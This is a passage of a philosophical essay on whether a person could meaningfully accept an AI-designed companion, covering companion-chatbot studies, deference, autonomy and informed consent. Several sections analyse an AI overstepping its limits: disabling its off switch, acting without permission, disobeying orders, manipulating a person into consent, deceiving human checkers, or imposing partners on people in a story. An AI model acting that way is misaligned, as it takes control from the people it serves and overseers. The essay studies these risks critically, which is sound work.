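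Boris's life in the machine was also much more enjoyable, and Rowland ran a version in which the two lives were equally happy. This time 73 of 81 people said Boris should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Most of the 73 said this was because reality matters in itself, and only one said that it made no difference.

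All these results make sense if most people value reality but would give it up for enough pleasure. Rowland's survey can't show how much pleasure it would take, because when the lives are equally happy, even a slight preference for reality is enough to make someone choose the real one.

This limits what Mara can decide in advance. Suppose she learns something about the companion that she dislikes. If she wouldn't accept it however happy the life would be, she can refuse today. But if she would put up with it for a happy enough life, she also needs to know how happy that life would be, which she can't imagine.

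### What to ask about a companion

*Contact with reality*, an essay about experience machines, distinguishes several possible problems with living in one. The user might be alone, because none of the "people" she meets are conscious. She might be mistaken about the simulated world or the real one, or she might not know that she is in a machine. Mara would avoid most of these problems, because she would know that the companion was artificial, and she would still live in the real world and have a real brother. But the companion might not be conscious, and then she would be alone when she was with it.

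De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, mentions Second Life, an online virtual world in which users find meaning. This is decent evidence that people can do without real surroundings, but much weaker evidence that they can do without real company, because other people control most of the characters that users meet there.

Mara is least able to judge how the companion would make her feel, but she can decide now how much it matters whether it has a mind and cares about her. She might decide to refuse any companion that isn't conscious, however delightful it is. She can't find out for herself whether this one is conscious, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, and caring may be even harder to identify in a mind unlike any human's. Somebody else would have to tell her whether the companion meets her condition, and possibly nobody can.

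It is easier to judge whether the companion could have refused her, because that is a fact about how the AI built it, and an honest AI could probably state it in a sentence or two. *Interpersonal Entanglement* doesn't discuss this, but *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* relies heavily on it. In that essay, a lonely novelist named Brad lives for decades with Amer, a superintelligent companion that a company has fitted to his personality. The essay supposes that Amer feels real emotions, means no harm and never gets a fact wrong. Brad is devoted to her and never tires of her. The essay still denies that this is love, because Amer can't leave, and it argues that an arrangement one party can't leave is a service and not a relationship.

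That seems too strong. A baby can't leave its mother, and breeders have spent thousands of years making dogs devoted to people, yet few people would call either bond a service. The argument is more convincing about marriage, where part of what people value is that someone who could leave keeps deciding to stay. The AI might offer to make Mara's companion able to leave, but it would presumably still design one it expected to stay. A good matchmaker also introduces people who are likely to stay together, but those people already have their own tastes, while the AI would be choosing the companion's. Mara can understand this and decide whether it bothers her without imagining an evening with the companion.

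Mara can partly judge what would happen to her existing ties. She knows whether she would accept seeing her brother once a month instead of every week, but she doesn't know whether that would happen, and the AI's forecast could be wrong. But some effects follow from what the companion is. A human spouse usually brings in-laws, who come for the holidays and help when someone is ill. According to the essay, joining two families is one of marriage's main functions, and same-sex marriage does this too, while a companion has no family to bring. A well-designed companion could make up for some of that by nagging Mara to see her friends. Amer does nearly the opposite, politely declining Brad's speaking invitations because she knows he is an introvert. Mara can ask which of these her companion would do.

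She should also ask who else has power over the companion, which she can do without predicting how pleasant it would be while it lasted. Late in the story, Brad faces a custody dispute over his adopted son, and prosecutors try to obtain everything he has told Amer in thirty years. He gets out an old typewriter to write something no one can extract from her. People with present-day companions already face similar problems. When OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in 2026, many users who had grown attached to it objected. One person, who described a happy ten-month marriage to an AI, couldn't stop crying after a change to the model led it to reject them.

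### Partners for everyone

Yudkowsky wrote a short story about a failed utopia in which an AI gives people ideal partners without asking. Stephen Grass wakes up in a stone cell, young again, with the most beautiful woman he has ever seen, who is in tears. A withered figure appears, and the woman tells him it is an AI. The man who made it wanted people to be happy, and thought this wish contained all the others. He also gave it 107 precautions, such as never wanting to lie to people or tamper with their minds. Then, over about three hours, it became far more powerful than he had expected.

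The AI has concluded that men and women can't make each other as happy as possible unless it alters their minds, which it doesn't want to do. So it has moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and created partners to suit them. Stephen has lost his wife Helen and their daughter Lisa, who will have long and happy lives without him. The AI expects humanity to be considerably happier within about a week. One of its precautions is to die if 90% of people ask it to. About 89.8% have already asked when Stephen does, and moments later the AI is gone, leaving everything it has done in place.

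Nothing in the story suggests that the AI's forecast is wrong. The AI even admits that it knows how people would have wanted its maker to program it, but says that he didn't program it to care. The maker knew that people can be mistaken about what will make them happy, so he didn't make their objections one of the precautions. His worry was reasonable, but leaving out objections gave Stephen no way to refuse. In the story, the maker's mistakes are treating happiness as a substitute for everything else people want and expecting a list of prohibitions to catch whatever he had missed.

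One of the prohibitions even made things worse, because the AI wouldn't change the couples and so separated them. In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky prefers the opposite remedy. He thinks men and women, on average, want rather different things from each other, and he bets that a few psychological nudges to both could remove 90% of the needless frustration for a large share of people. Their partners would still not be tailored to them. It isn't obvious that this interferes with people less, because a nudge directly changes what someone wants, while a tailored partner leaves her wants alone, at least at first.

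Yudkowsky's main objection in the essay is to partners without minds, so it doesn't apply to the story, where the woman in the cell has feelings and swears that she wouldn't have done this to anyone. But he also imagines men and women settling on opposite sides of the galaxy with their perfect partners, and calls this "kind of sad". He would like humanity to stay together for now, but concedes that he can't quite argue that this wish should bind anyone who doesn't share it.

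Some of the story's early readers liked the world it describes. Nobody there grows old, everyone has someone to love, and the men and women could meet again once they had rebuilt enough technology to travel between planets. One reader answered that by then they would be too content to bother, and called this the most horrifying part. Another proposed a safer wish, that he would never regret making it. Someone replied that the AI could grant this by removing his ability to feel regret.

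If everyone in the story is sincerely glad a year later, we can't object that the AI has made them miserable. But their gladness doesn't show that they got what they had cared about. Stephen wanted to bring up Lisa and keep his promises to Helen, and he has done neither, however cheerful he has become. A hedonist would say these things were worth having only for the happiness they brought. Most people in Rowland's survey would disagree, because they thought something besides happiness counts. But if Stephen no longer thinks he has lost anything, the answer depends on whether his old values or his new ones should count, and his gladness can't settle that.

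Stephen's complaint that the AI never asked him is still fully valid. If a man's friends sell his house while he is abroad and buy him a nicer one, he may come to love it and still be right that they shouldn't have done it. But the complaint wouldn't apply if the AI had made Stephen an offer and let him refuse, as Mara's AI is doing. Mara's remaining concerns are what she would lose and whom she might let down, and she can think about some of that now.

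The story also leaves out people who would rather have an ordinary partner when most others have accepted a designed one. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* raises the possibility that human connection will become a luxury that some people want but can't get. A survey of those who had accepted a designed companion would miss these people, even if every respondent was delighted. Mara's choice would make almost no difference to them, but an AI that made the same offer to a billion people would have to take them into account.

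### What present companions show

No experiment can test an offer like Mara's, because nobody has built an AI that designs companions with superhuman skill. Experiments with existing systems can show whether people's first impressions of a companion last, and whether people keep enjoying the things they find hard to give up. The second question matters because psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes more each year while enjoying them less.

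Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), using Llama-3.1-70B, a language model much smaller than the leading ones. They identified a pattern in its internal activity associated with relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and taking a personal interest in the user. By strengthening or weakening this pattern, they created five versions of the model, from cold and formal to extremely warm.

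In Kirk and colleagues' main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a randomly assigned version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

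After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, about half because people tired of the warm versions and the rest because they grew to like the cold ones. They found both equally helpful.

Wanting moved in the opposite direction. In weekly reports, people with warm versions were on average about 6 points sadder when their conversations ended than people with cold versions. Their sadness also grew faster over the month, even though they felt less and less understood. By the end, they were about 6 points keener to seek out AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no detectable effect of this kind a month later.

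Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's liking and wanting changed. Both rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. When they combined warm versions with personal conversations, the estimate was one for every 11.

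The word "dependence" may be a bit strong for what the researchers measured. Being sad that something is ending isn't the same as craving it, and most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Someone might feel the same at the end of an evening class. But people didn't seem to benefit much from the conversations. Talking to a warm version improved their mood slightly more than talking to a cold one, and this advantage shrank over the month. At the end, the two groups did not detectably differ in emotional health, loneliness or social connection. People who had discussed personal matters had marginally worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics.

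When Mara's AI predicts that she will treasure the companion, the prediction might mean that she will enjoy it or that she will hate to lose it, so she should ask for a separate forecast of each. If she tries the companion for a month and then can't bear to give it up, she should be cautious about treating that as proof that it suits her. One wonderful evening would be even weaker evidence. She also can't predict the next ten years by extending the trend from one month. If the gap in the trial had kept closing at the same rate, it would have vanished after about eleven more conversations, but it could equally have levelled off at 3 points.

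If Mara cares whether her companion is conscious, the trial also gives her a reason to decide before she starts what would convince her. After four weeks with a warm version, people rated AI 11 points higher on seeming conscious, and their belief that it really was conscious was 5 points stronger. Everyone had talked to the same underlying model, set to different levels of warmth. Turning up the warmth is unlikely to have given the model more of a mind, so people were probably responding to its manner. Mara might likewise come to feel sure that someone was there, but her feeling would be poor evidence of it.

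Feeling understood is no more reliable. Among people whose model had no memory of earlier conversations, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalised to them than those with a cold version did. Giving the model a memory made little difference to most of the results. So a companion could make Mara feel deeply known by being warm in a fairly general way.

A superhuman designer might avoid some of these problems. Its companion could change as Mara did, so that she never tired of it, and could leave her healthier and closer to her friends. But the designer could also be much better at making her want something that did her no good. In the trial, the warmest version put people off, and a moderately warm one produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues found that level of warmth for a whole population by trying five settings. An AI with years of Mara's messages could look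 for the level that would make her most attached.

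## Deferring to the AI, and what that does to autonomy

Mara's feeling that a companion understands her may reflect little more than its warmth, so she might do better to let the AI decide for her. She would then be deferring to it, which means accepting its judgement in place of her own because she expects it to be better. People defer to electricians about wiring without worry, but Mara would be deferring about whom to love and how to live.

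### Expecting a good result without foreseeing it

In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines playing chess against a much stronger opponent. He can't predict the opponent's moves, because if he could, he would be able to play just as well. But he can confidently expect to lose. Similarly, Mara might expect the AI to give her a good life even though she can't picture that life.

Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, makes a similar claim about humanity as a whole. He thinks people who never built superintelligent AI would make a future orders of magnitude worse than people who had the help of a friendly one. People hold fewer than ten things in working memory, and he finds it absurd to expect them to match a mind that attends to millions of complex thoughts at once. But the AI might set up some guardrails and give many of the choices back to people, so he doesn't conclude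 that it should decide everything.

Both arguments depend on knowing what the AI is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky expects to lose because he knows his opponent is trying to win. If the opponent wanted to arrange the pieces in a pretty pattern, he couldn't predict the winner from its skill. People have already managed to aim Soares's friendly AI at what they would ideally want. One reader complained that this is like asking how likely a good outcome is, given a machine that produces good outcomes. If an AI's makers haven't managed to aim it this way, Soares expects it to destroy almost everything of value, so he isn't telling anyone to defer to whichever AI arrives first.

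The rules of chess define winning, but nothing comparable defines a good life. The AI's skill is a reason for Mara to defer to it if it aims at her good, but a reason to keep away if it aims at making her attached, because she can then confidently expect to become attached.

Developers try to give AI systems good aims through training, but the training may not reward what they intended. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested a preference model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over a user's judgement, for example by telling her what to do, and collected 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest barely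 changed how often the user's judgement was taken over. The prompts weren't typical of real use, but the result shows that a developer can aim for honesty and helpfulness without doing much to discourage such answers.

### What a good record shows

Mara might look at how the AI's earlier advice turned out. Suppose it has advised her well on all twenty matters she brought to it, such as which job to take and whether to have a knee operation. She could check that advice, but she can't check what the AI says about her eighth year with the companion.

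Say she began with three possibilities in mind:

- a 50% chance that the AI was a mediocre adviser, right 60% of the time
- a 40% chance that it was very skilled and aimed at her good
- a 10% chance that it was very skilled and aimed at her approval.

A mediocre adviser would be right twenty times in a row only about once in 27,000 attempts (0.6²⁰), so she can practically rule out that the AI is mediocre. But a very skilled AI would give good advice whenever she could check it, whether it aimed at her good or at her approval, because good advice also wins approval. The record therefore leaves those two possibilities in their original ratio of four to one. Her confidence that the AI aims at her good rises from 40% to 80%, and another thousand successes wouldn't raise it further.

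The AI's record would be better evidence if the AI couldn't predict which answers people would check. Mara could ask it a hundred questions that look impossible to check and pay specialists to spend a month on five of them. An AI that gave bad advice only when it expected nobody to check would then risk being caught. But a superhuman AI might guess which questions people were able to investigate, and no specialist could check its advice about a kind of life that nobody has lived.

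*What Success Might Look Like* is more hopeful. It describes Alice, who runs a company whose superintelligent AI works far beyond her understanding. She judges the AI by its effects on things she recognises, as a shopper can tell a kettle is broken without knowing how to make one. When the effects are hard to judge, people have to work with the AI to break the problem into parts they can judge.

This seems right for kettles, which usually show their faults quickly. A companion might narrow Mara's interests so gradually that nobody noticed for years, and by then she might not mind. The essay also accepts that a superintelligent AI would be able to deceive a human checker, and relies on other AIs to catch the deception. Mara would then need to know those AIs' goals.

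### Taking the AI's word about what is good

Some of the AI's advice would be about moral questions. It might tell Mara that she wouldn't be wronging her friends by seeing less of them. Many people would take an expert's word about a boiler but feel uneasy about taking anyone's word about right and wrong.

Alison Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, gives the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat. A reliable friend tells her it is wrong, and Eleanor believes this without thinking it through. Hills allows that people might gain moral knowledge this way. But Eleanor doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong, so she can't explain it to anyone or work out whether leather shoes are wrong too. Hills thinks this understanding matters, and that acting well involves acting for the right reasons as well as doing the right thing.

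Sarah McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, sees the unease about moral deference as a problem for moral realists, who believe that there are facts about right and wrong. If so, some people presumably know more of these facts than others, and it is unclear why deferring to them should seem odd. She has also pointed out that moral experts are hard to identify. Anyone can check a weather forecaster by looking out of the window, but we can check a moral adviser only by using our own moral judgement, so an adviser's good record partly reflects how often they agreed with us.

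Hills's point matters in practice for Mara. If she accepted the life only because the AI called it good, she couldn't tell later whether some surprising change had made it bad. But Eleanor could have thought about meat for herself, whereas Mara may be unable to understand the companion however hard she thinks. Refusing to defer wouldn't give her that understanding, so she has less to lose by deferring than Eleanor does.

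Conitzer thinks that trusting a superintelligent AI would be easier if moral realism were true. There would then be moral facts to discover, and the AI would be more likely than people to discover them. It might then act on them, either from a natural inclination or because its training had pushed it far enough toward doing so. If there are no moral facts, nothing would guide the AI in situations its instructions didn't cover, and mistakes in the instructions would be harder to survive.

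Conitzer adds that people might not like the moral facts. The right thing for the AI to do might be to let humanity die out gradually and fill the universe with a society of lizards. If an AI announced this, nobody could easily tell whether it had made a moral discovery or gone wrong. An AI could also know every moral fact without caring about any of them.

Some people worry about the opposite mistake. If there are moral facts and an AI follows people's existing preferences, it might use nearly all the resources it controls for things that don't matter. Others suggest that some moral facts could hold only for human beings. These would help Mara most, since she wants to know what is good for someone like her, but she would still have to take the AI's word for what they were.

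### An AI with a reason to ask

Mara might feel safer deferring to an AI that also deferred to her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI would have a reason to defer to a person. In the game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or tell a person its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for her, but it isn't sure what that is.

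If she always judges correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision. She switches it off only when the action would be bad for her, and in that case being off is also better for the robot. Waiting is strictly better than the other two options if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

Suppose Mara's AI has a plan that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to her, while doing nothing is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth

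0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1.

If Mara always judges correctly, she accepts the plan when it is good and refuses it when it is bad. Asking her is then worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

If she is right with probability *q*, she accepts a good plan with probability *q* and a bad one with probability 1 − *q*. Asking her is worth

0.5 × 10*q* − 0.5 × 8(1 − *q*) = 9*q* − 4.

This is more than 1 only if *q* is above 5/9, or about 0.56. If Mara is right 80% of the time, asking is worth 3.2. If she is right only 50% of the time, asking is worth 0.5, and the AI does better by acting without asking.

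Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to nursery alone. Letting the toddler switch the car off would be reckless, because a small child can't tell good driving from bad. Mara is an intelligent adult, but if she can't picture the life she is judging, her *q* might not be much higher than the toddler's.

They mostly model a person who makes mistakes when little is at stake and gets important decisions right. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this kind of assumption typically unrealistic and works out what the robot should do for any pattern of human error. Mara's pattern could be the reverse. She is good at choosing lunch, but she is probably at her worst when the AI offers her a new way of living. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers players who may have only partial information.

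The game also assumes that the AI can learn what Mara wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, find out what it needed and decide for itself. Suppose the AI's model of Mara lets it judge plans correctly 95% of the time. Deciding by itself is then worth 9 × 0.95 − 4 = 4.55, compared with 3.2 for leaving the decision to a Mara who is right 80% of the time. It would gain nothing by also asking her, because her opinion wouldn't be reliable enough to overturn its own. As the AI's model of Mara improves, she has more reason to defer to it, but it also has less reason to let her decide.

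### When the AI is wrong about her

These figures assume that the AI's estimates are correct. Suppose it is 90% sure that the plan is good. To the AI, acting looks worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 8 = 8.2,

and asking a Mara who is right 80% of the time looks worth

0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 8 = 7.04.

So it acts. But if the chance that the plan is good is really 30%, acting is worth

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 8 = −2.6,

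and asking would have been worth

0.3 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 8 = 1.28.

The AI harms her on average while trying to help, but would have helped her on average if it had asked. It could make the same kind of mistake by underestimating her judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an AI will be hard to correct if it is too confident about what people want, and won't be much use if it isn't confident enough. A designer therefore can't solve the problem just by making the AI doubt everything.

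*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who gives a robot one order after another and sometimes gives the wrong one. The robot can use the orders to estimate what she wants, then do whatever seems best by that estimate. If it has the right model of her, the ideal version of this robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and does better unless she never makes a mistake. The more mistakes she makes, the more it eventually gains by disobeying, although it takes longer to learn what she wants.

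This can reverse if the AI's model of Mara leaves out something she cares about. Suppose the AI thinks Mara chooses how to spend her time by weighing company, comfort and amusement, and it doesn't know she promised to visit her brother. She tells it to keep Sundays free. No combination of company, comfort and amusement explains this order, so the AI treats it as a mistake and books a Sunday concert. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with gaps like this disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than robots that obeyed every order. Including extra things that the person didn't care about was much less harmful. It made robots more obedient, and they still did better than robots that obeyed every order.

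They also tested a precaution in which the robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally and checks how many of them its model could explain. If the model often fails to explain them, the robot assumes its model is missing something and keeps obeying. This improved the results for robots with incomplete models and did no harm to the others. Milli and colleagues think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

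The precaution would catch the missing promise, because Mara's orders about Sundays reveal it, but it might miss something that matters only in the new life. An AI could fully understand every order she has given and still know nothing about a kind of loneliness that only people with such companions feel.

### Permission that isn't evidence

In both models, the person's decision matters only because it carries information. But Mara's answer also gives or withholds permission, and this could matter even if she were guessing.

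A designer could represent this by subtracting a penalty, *k*, whenever the AI acts without permission. If Mara is guessing, asking is worth 0.5 and acting without asking is worth 1 − *k*, so the AI will ask if *k* is above 0.5. But if the plan were worth +1,000 or −800, asking would be worth 50 and acting 100 − *k*, so *k* would have to be above 50. A fixed penalty that is large enough for small decisions can therefore be too small for large ones, where she would presumably want the most protection. The designer could instead forbid the AI to act without permission whatever the stakes, which is roughly how we treat surgery on competent adults.

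The usual reason for such a rule is autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own reasons and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes personal autonomy, which someone can show in any part of life, from moral autonomy, the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. Eleanor's borrowed belief about meat may fall short of moral autonomy while hardly affecting the rest of her life, but Mara's deference would affect nearly all of hers.

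### Whether Mara can defer autonomously

Suppose Mara says, "I've thought about it, and I want the AI to choose." It isn't obvious whether she is giving up her autonomy or using it.

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argued that people have desires about their own desires. A man may want both to drink and to stay sober, and also want to act on his desire to stay sober. If he does, he is acting on the desire he wants to act on. Philosophers have used this idea to explain autonomy. By this standard, Mara can defer autonomously if she wants to follow the AI's advice and also wants to act on that desire.

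Critics asked why the higher desire should count as what she really wants. If it needs the backing of a still higher desire, the series never ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first answered that a person can make a decisive commitment. He later appealed to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning she feels no "restlessness or resistance" towards them. The later answer seems dangerous in Mara's case, because a skilled AI could be extremely good at removing restlessness.

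Other philosophers think autonomy depends on something other than a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Gary Watson, who appeals to a person's judgement that her action makes sense given her values, and Michael Bratman, who appeals to her policies. Mara could meet Watson's condition by judging that she cares about having a good life and that the AI chooses better than she does. She could meet Bratman's with a settled policy of following the AI's advice about money but not about her family.

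Gerald Dworkin (1988), in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy*, describes autonomy as a capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. He also requires that this reflection be free of corrupting influences such as manipulation. One of his examples is Odysseus, who orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore any later pleas to release him. Odysseus gives up his freedom for an hour, but he is carrying out his own plan. Mara could likewise defer to the AI as part of her own plan. But Odysseus knew what the danger was and when it would end, and he got his freedom back once the ship had passed. If deferring to the AI gradually left Mara unable to question it, she would lose the capacity Dworkin cares about, even though she had used it when she chose to defer.

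John Christman's test in *The Politics of Persons* (2009) is roughly whether someone would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on how it arose. If Mara wants to defer to the AI because she looked at twenty pieces of its advice and found them good, she would probably be comfortable with that history. If she wants to defer because the AI always answered before she had finished thinking, until she stopped bothering to think, she might be dismayed to find this out, and on Christman's view her dismay would count against her autonomy. The test works only if the AI hasn't also shaped how she reflects on her past. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) treats Dworkin and Christman as offering one answer to the problem of the endless series, and Frankfurt and Bratman as offering another.

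Suppose Mara defers so completely that she values only doing what the AI says. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, describes one approach on which people can be autonomous whatever they value, as long as they accept their values on their own. Mara could then still be autonomous if she accepted obedience on her own. On another approach, she must be able to revise her values in the light of reasonable ones, so a life of pure obedience would suggest that she had lost her autonomy. The second approach fits most people's reaction better, but somebody has to decide which values are reasonable, and the AI might offer to do that too.

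On these accounts, it is fairly clear that Mara can let the AI choose quite a lot for her and still govern her own life, provided she understands why she is deferring, nobody tricked her into it, and she can stop. The accounts disagree about deference that has no limits and can't be reversed.

### Doctors

A natural reply is that people already defer to doctors on matters of life and death, and nobody thinks a patient loses her autonomy by taking the pills they prescribe.

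Sharma and colleagues discuss this comparison. A doctor controls access to medicines and shapes what the patient believes about her own body, so the doctor's judgement always has some potential to displace hers. Whether this harms her depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her best interest. Medicine has responded with ethical training and principles that protect the patient's autonomy and welfare.

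The comparison is reassuring about deference in general, but much less so about deferring to Mara's AI. A patient usually knows what she wants from treatment, such as walking without pain, and defers about how to get it. Mara would also defer about what to want. The patient can also ask another doctor, who has treated other people with the same complaint. Mara could ask another AI, but it would have no earlier cases to learn from either.

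### Acting for her own good

Suppose Mara refuses and the AI goes ahead anyway, because it predicts that she will be grateful. This is paternalism, or interfering with someone for her own good without her agreement. Many people accept a mild form of it. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill says that we may grab a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. Mill's reason is that the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

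Mara's case differs from that of the man on the bridge, though the AI might argue that she too is refusing without knowing the facts. The man lacks one fact, and a minute later someone can show him the broken planks. If ignorance alone were enough to justify interference, the AI could overrule Mara about everything she didn't understand, and its power would be greatest where she was least able to object. A sensible limit would be to let the AI interfere only when it could soon give her an explanation she could check. That would allow it to stop her from swallowing bleach but not to impose a life on her that she couldn't comprehend.

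The AI could avoid overruling Mara by getting her to agree. Without saying anything false, it might mention the companion on the evening after a funeral, when it knows she will say yes. Philosophers often describe manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. That description is hard to apply to an AI that can predict the effect of every sentence it might say, because whatever it says, it has in some sense chosen the result.

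The off-switch game helps show when an AI would have a reason to manipulate Mara. If it manipulates her into saying yes, it learns nothing from her answer, and the plan is worth 1, the same as if it had never asked. If she is right 80% of the time, asking her honestly is worth 3.2, so an AI that cares about how her life goes would leave her alone to think. But if she is only guessing, asking honestly is worth 0.5, and the AI does better by manipulating her. The penalty for acting without permission doesn't prevent this, because a manipulated yes avoids the penalty. So the AI has the most reason to manipulate her about lives she can't judge, unless its designer also specifies that a manipulated yes doesn't count as permission.

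### How people defer to chatbots now

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of these problems in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during a week in December 2025. An AI system classified the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read them. The researchers call people disempowered to the extent that those people hold false beliefs about their situation, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. By this definition, deference is a problem only if it has at least one of these effects.

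A single conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. The most common severe kind, a chatbot confirming delusions or making things up, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe cases of people handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

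People usually deferred to the chatbot without any pressure from it. They asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and it told them that a partner was toxic or wrote a message for them to send. Some returned dozens of times for the next instruction, and few of them argued with the answers.

Signs of actual harm were less common. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief, and often to have acted on it. In about 1 in 5,600, they had done something that seemed to go against their own values. Some had sent a message the chatbot wrote and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, these signs were more frequent when people treated the chatbot as an authority or were strongly attached to it. Mara would probably do both. These links are only correlations, though, and people who are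 already struggling may be more likely to defer, get attached and come to harm.

The researchers think the true rates of harm are probably higher, because they could count only what people mentioned in the same conversation. Someone who regretted a decision a month later might never tell the chatbot. The classifier also made mistakes, and other companies' chatbots may behave differently.

To find out whether people liked these conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 others that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true of all three kinds of harm: distorted beliefs, value judgements handed to the chatbot, and actions handed to it. The researchers suggest that people may prefer such answers in the short term, or may have a lasting wish to defer. We can't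 tell which from the ratings, because each person rated only the conversation they had, without seeing an alternative.

In conversations with signs of actual harm, people who had acted against their values or accepted judgements that weren't their own gave fewer thumbs up than average, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it. People who had come to believe something false gave more than average. People can resent a message that didn't sound like them, but someone who has accepted a false belief usually thinks the chatbot has helped. If Mara deferred to the AI and it misled her about the companion, she would probably rate it highly too.

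## Informed consent to what cannot be fully described

A high rating from Mara wouldn't show that she had agreed to the companion in the first place. A surgeon who operates without permission wrongs his patient even if she thanks him afterwards. Doctors therefore ask for informed consent, which is voluntary permission from a competent person who understands what matters about the treatment. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp describe this permission as an "autonomous authorization". The usual account has five elements:

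- Competence: the person is able to make this kind of decision.
- Disclosure: someone tells her what matters about it.
- Understanding: she takes in what she hears.
- Voluntariness: nobody forces or manipulates her.
- Authorisation: she actually gives permission.

An outcome that a person hasn't considered before can meet all five. The widower who hears about sharing a house with friends can ask about the rent, take time to think and say yes.

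When an outcome has never been experienced, informed consent is difficult mainly because it requires understanding. The disclosure requirement can still be met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that people can consent to a drug whose side effects nobody has discovered yet. Similarly, if nobody knows what life with the companion will feel like, the AI can meet the requirement by saying so. Mara still won't know what that life is like, and philosophers disagree about whether her consent requires her to know.

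Nearly every element of informed consent is hard to apply to an incomprehensible outcome. It would be odd to call Mara incompetent, because doctors use the word to separate people who can make a decision from people who can't, and no human could understand this one. Disclosure is harder, because the law has three standards for what a doctor should mention: whatever doctors usually mention, whatever a reasonable patient would want to know, or whatever this particular patient would want to know. No profession has customs for offering a life like Mara's, and no reasonable person has learned what to ask about it. That leaves the standard based on Mara herself, but the AI would then choose what to tell her using the same model of her that it can use to predict what would persuade her.

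Authorisation is also a problem, because people agree to things as described to them. Jacobs (2023) points out in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* that someone who agrees to a treatment described one way may not agree to it described another way. If a life is incomprehensible to Mara, any description she could follow would leave out most of it and would also fit many lives she would hate. Her consent would be close to a general permission for the AI to do whatever it thought best, and bioethicists usually disapprove of patients giving doctors that kind of permission.

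A valid refusal requires much less understanding than valid consent. Suppose a patient turns down a safe operation because he has misunderstood a simple fact, and there is no time to correct him. His refusal isn't informed, but present medical practice still forbids doctors to operate on him by force. Mara can therefore know too little to give valid consent and still be entitled to refuse.

### What a person needs to know

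Consent can't require knowing what an outcome is like, or nobody could consent to anything for the first time. Jacobs notes that bone marrow donation and dental implants involve kinds of pain that patients haven't felt before, and doctors don't turn those patients away.

At the other extreme, the bioethicists Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich think a patient needs to understand only that someone is asking for her consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she would be allowing. They expect the doctor to disclose much more, but think the patient's consent can be valid even if she doesn't take the rest in. This standard seems too low, because it would let Mara consent to the companion without understanding whether she would be able to leave.

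Keren and Lev (2022), in *Informed Consent, Error and Suspending Ignorance*, focus on error rather than ignorance. They argue that a person with a poor understanding can still consent if she knows it is poor and withholds judgement accordingly. This view fits Mara's case well. If she accepts because she imagines a wittier husband, she is agreeing to something nobody has offered her. But she isn't mistaken about what she is doing if she accepts knowing that she has no idea what the life will be like, even if she wishes she knew more.

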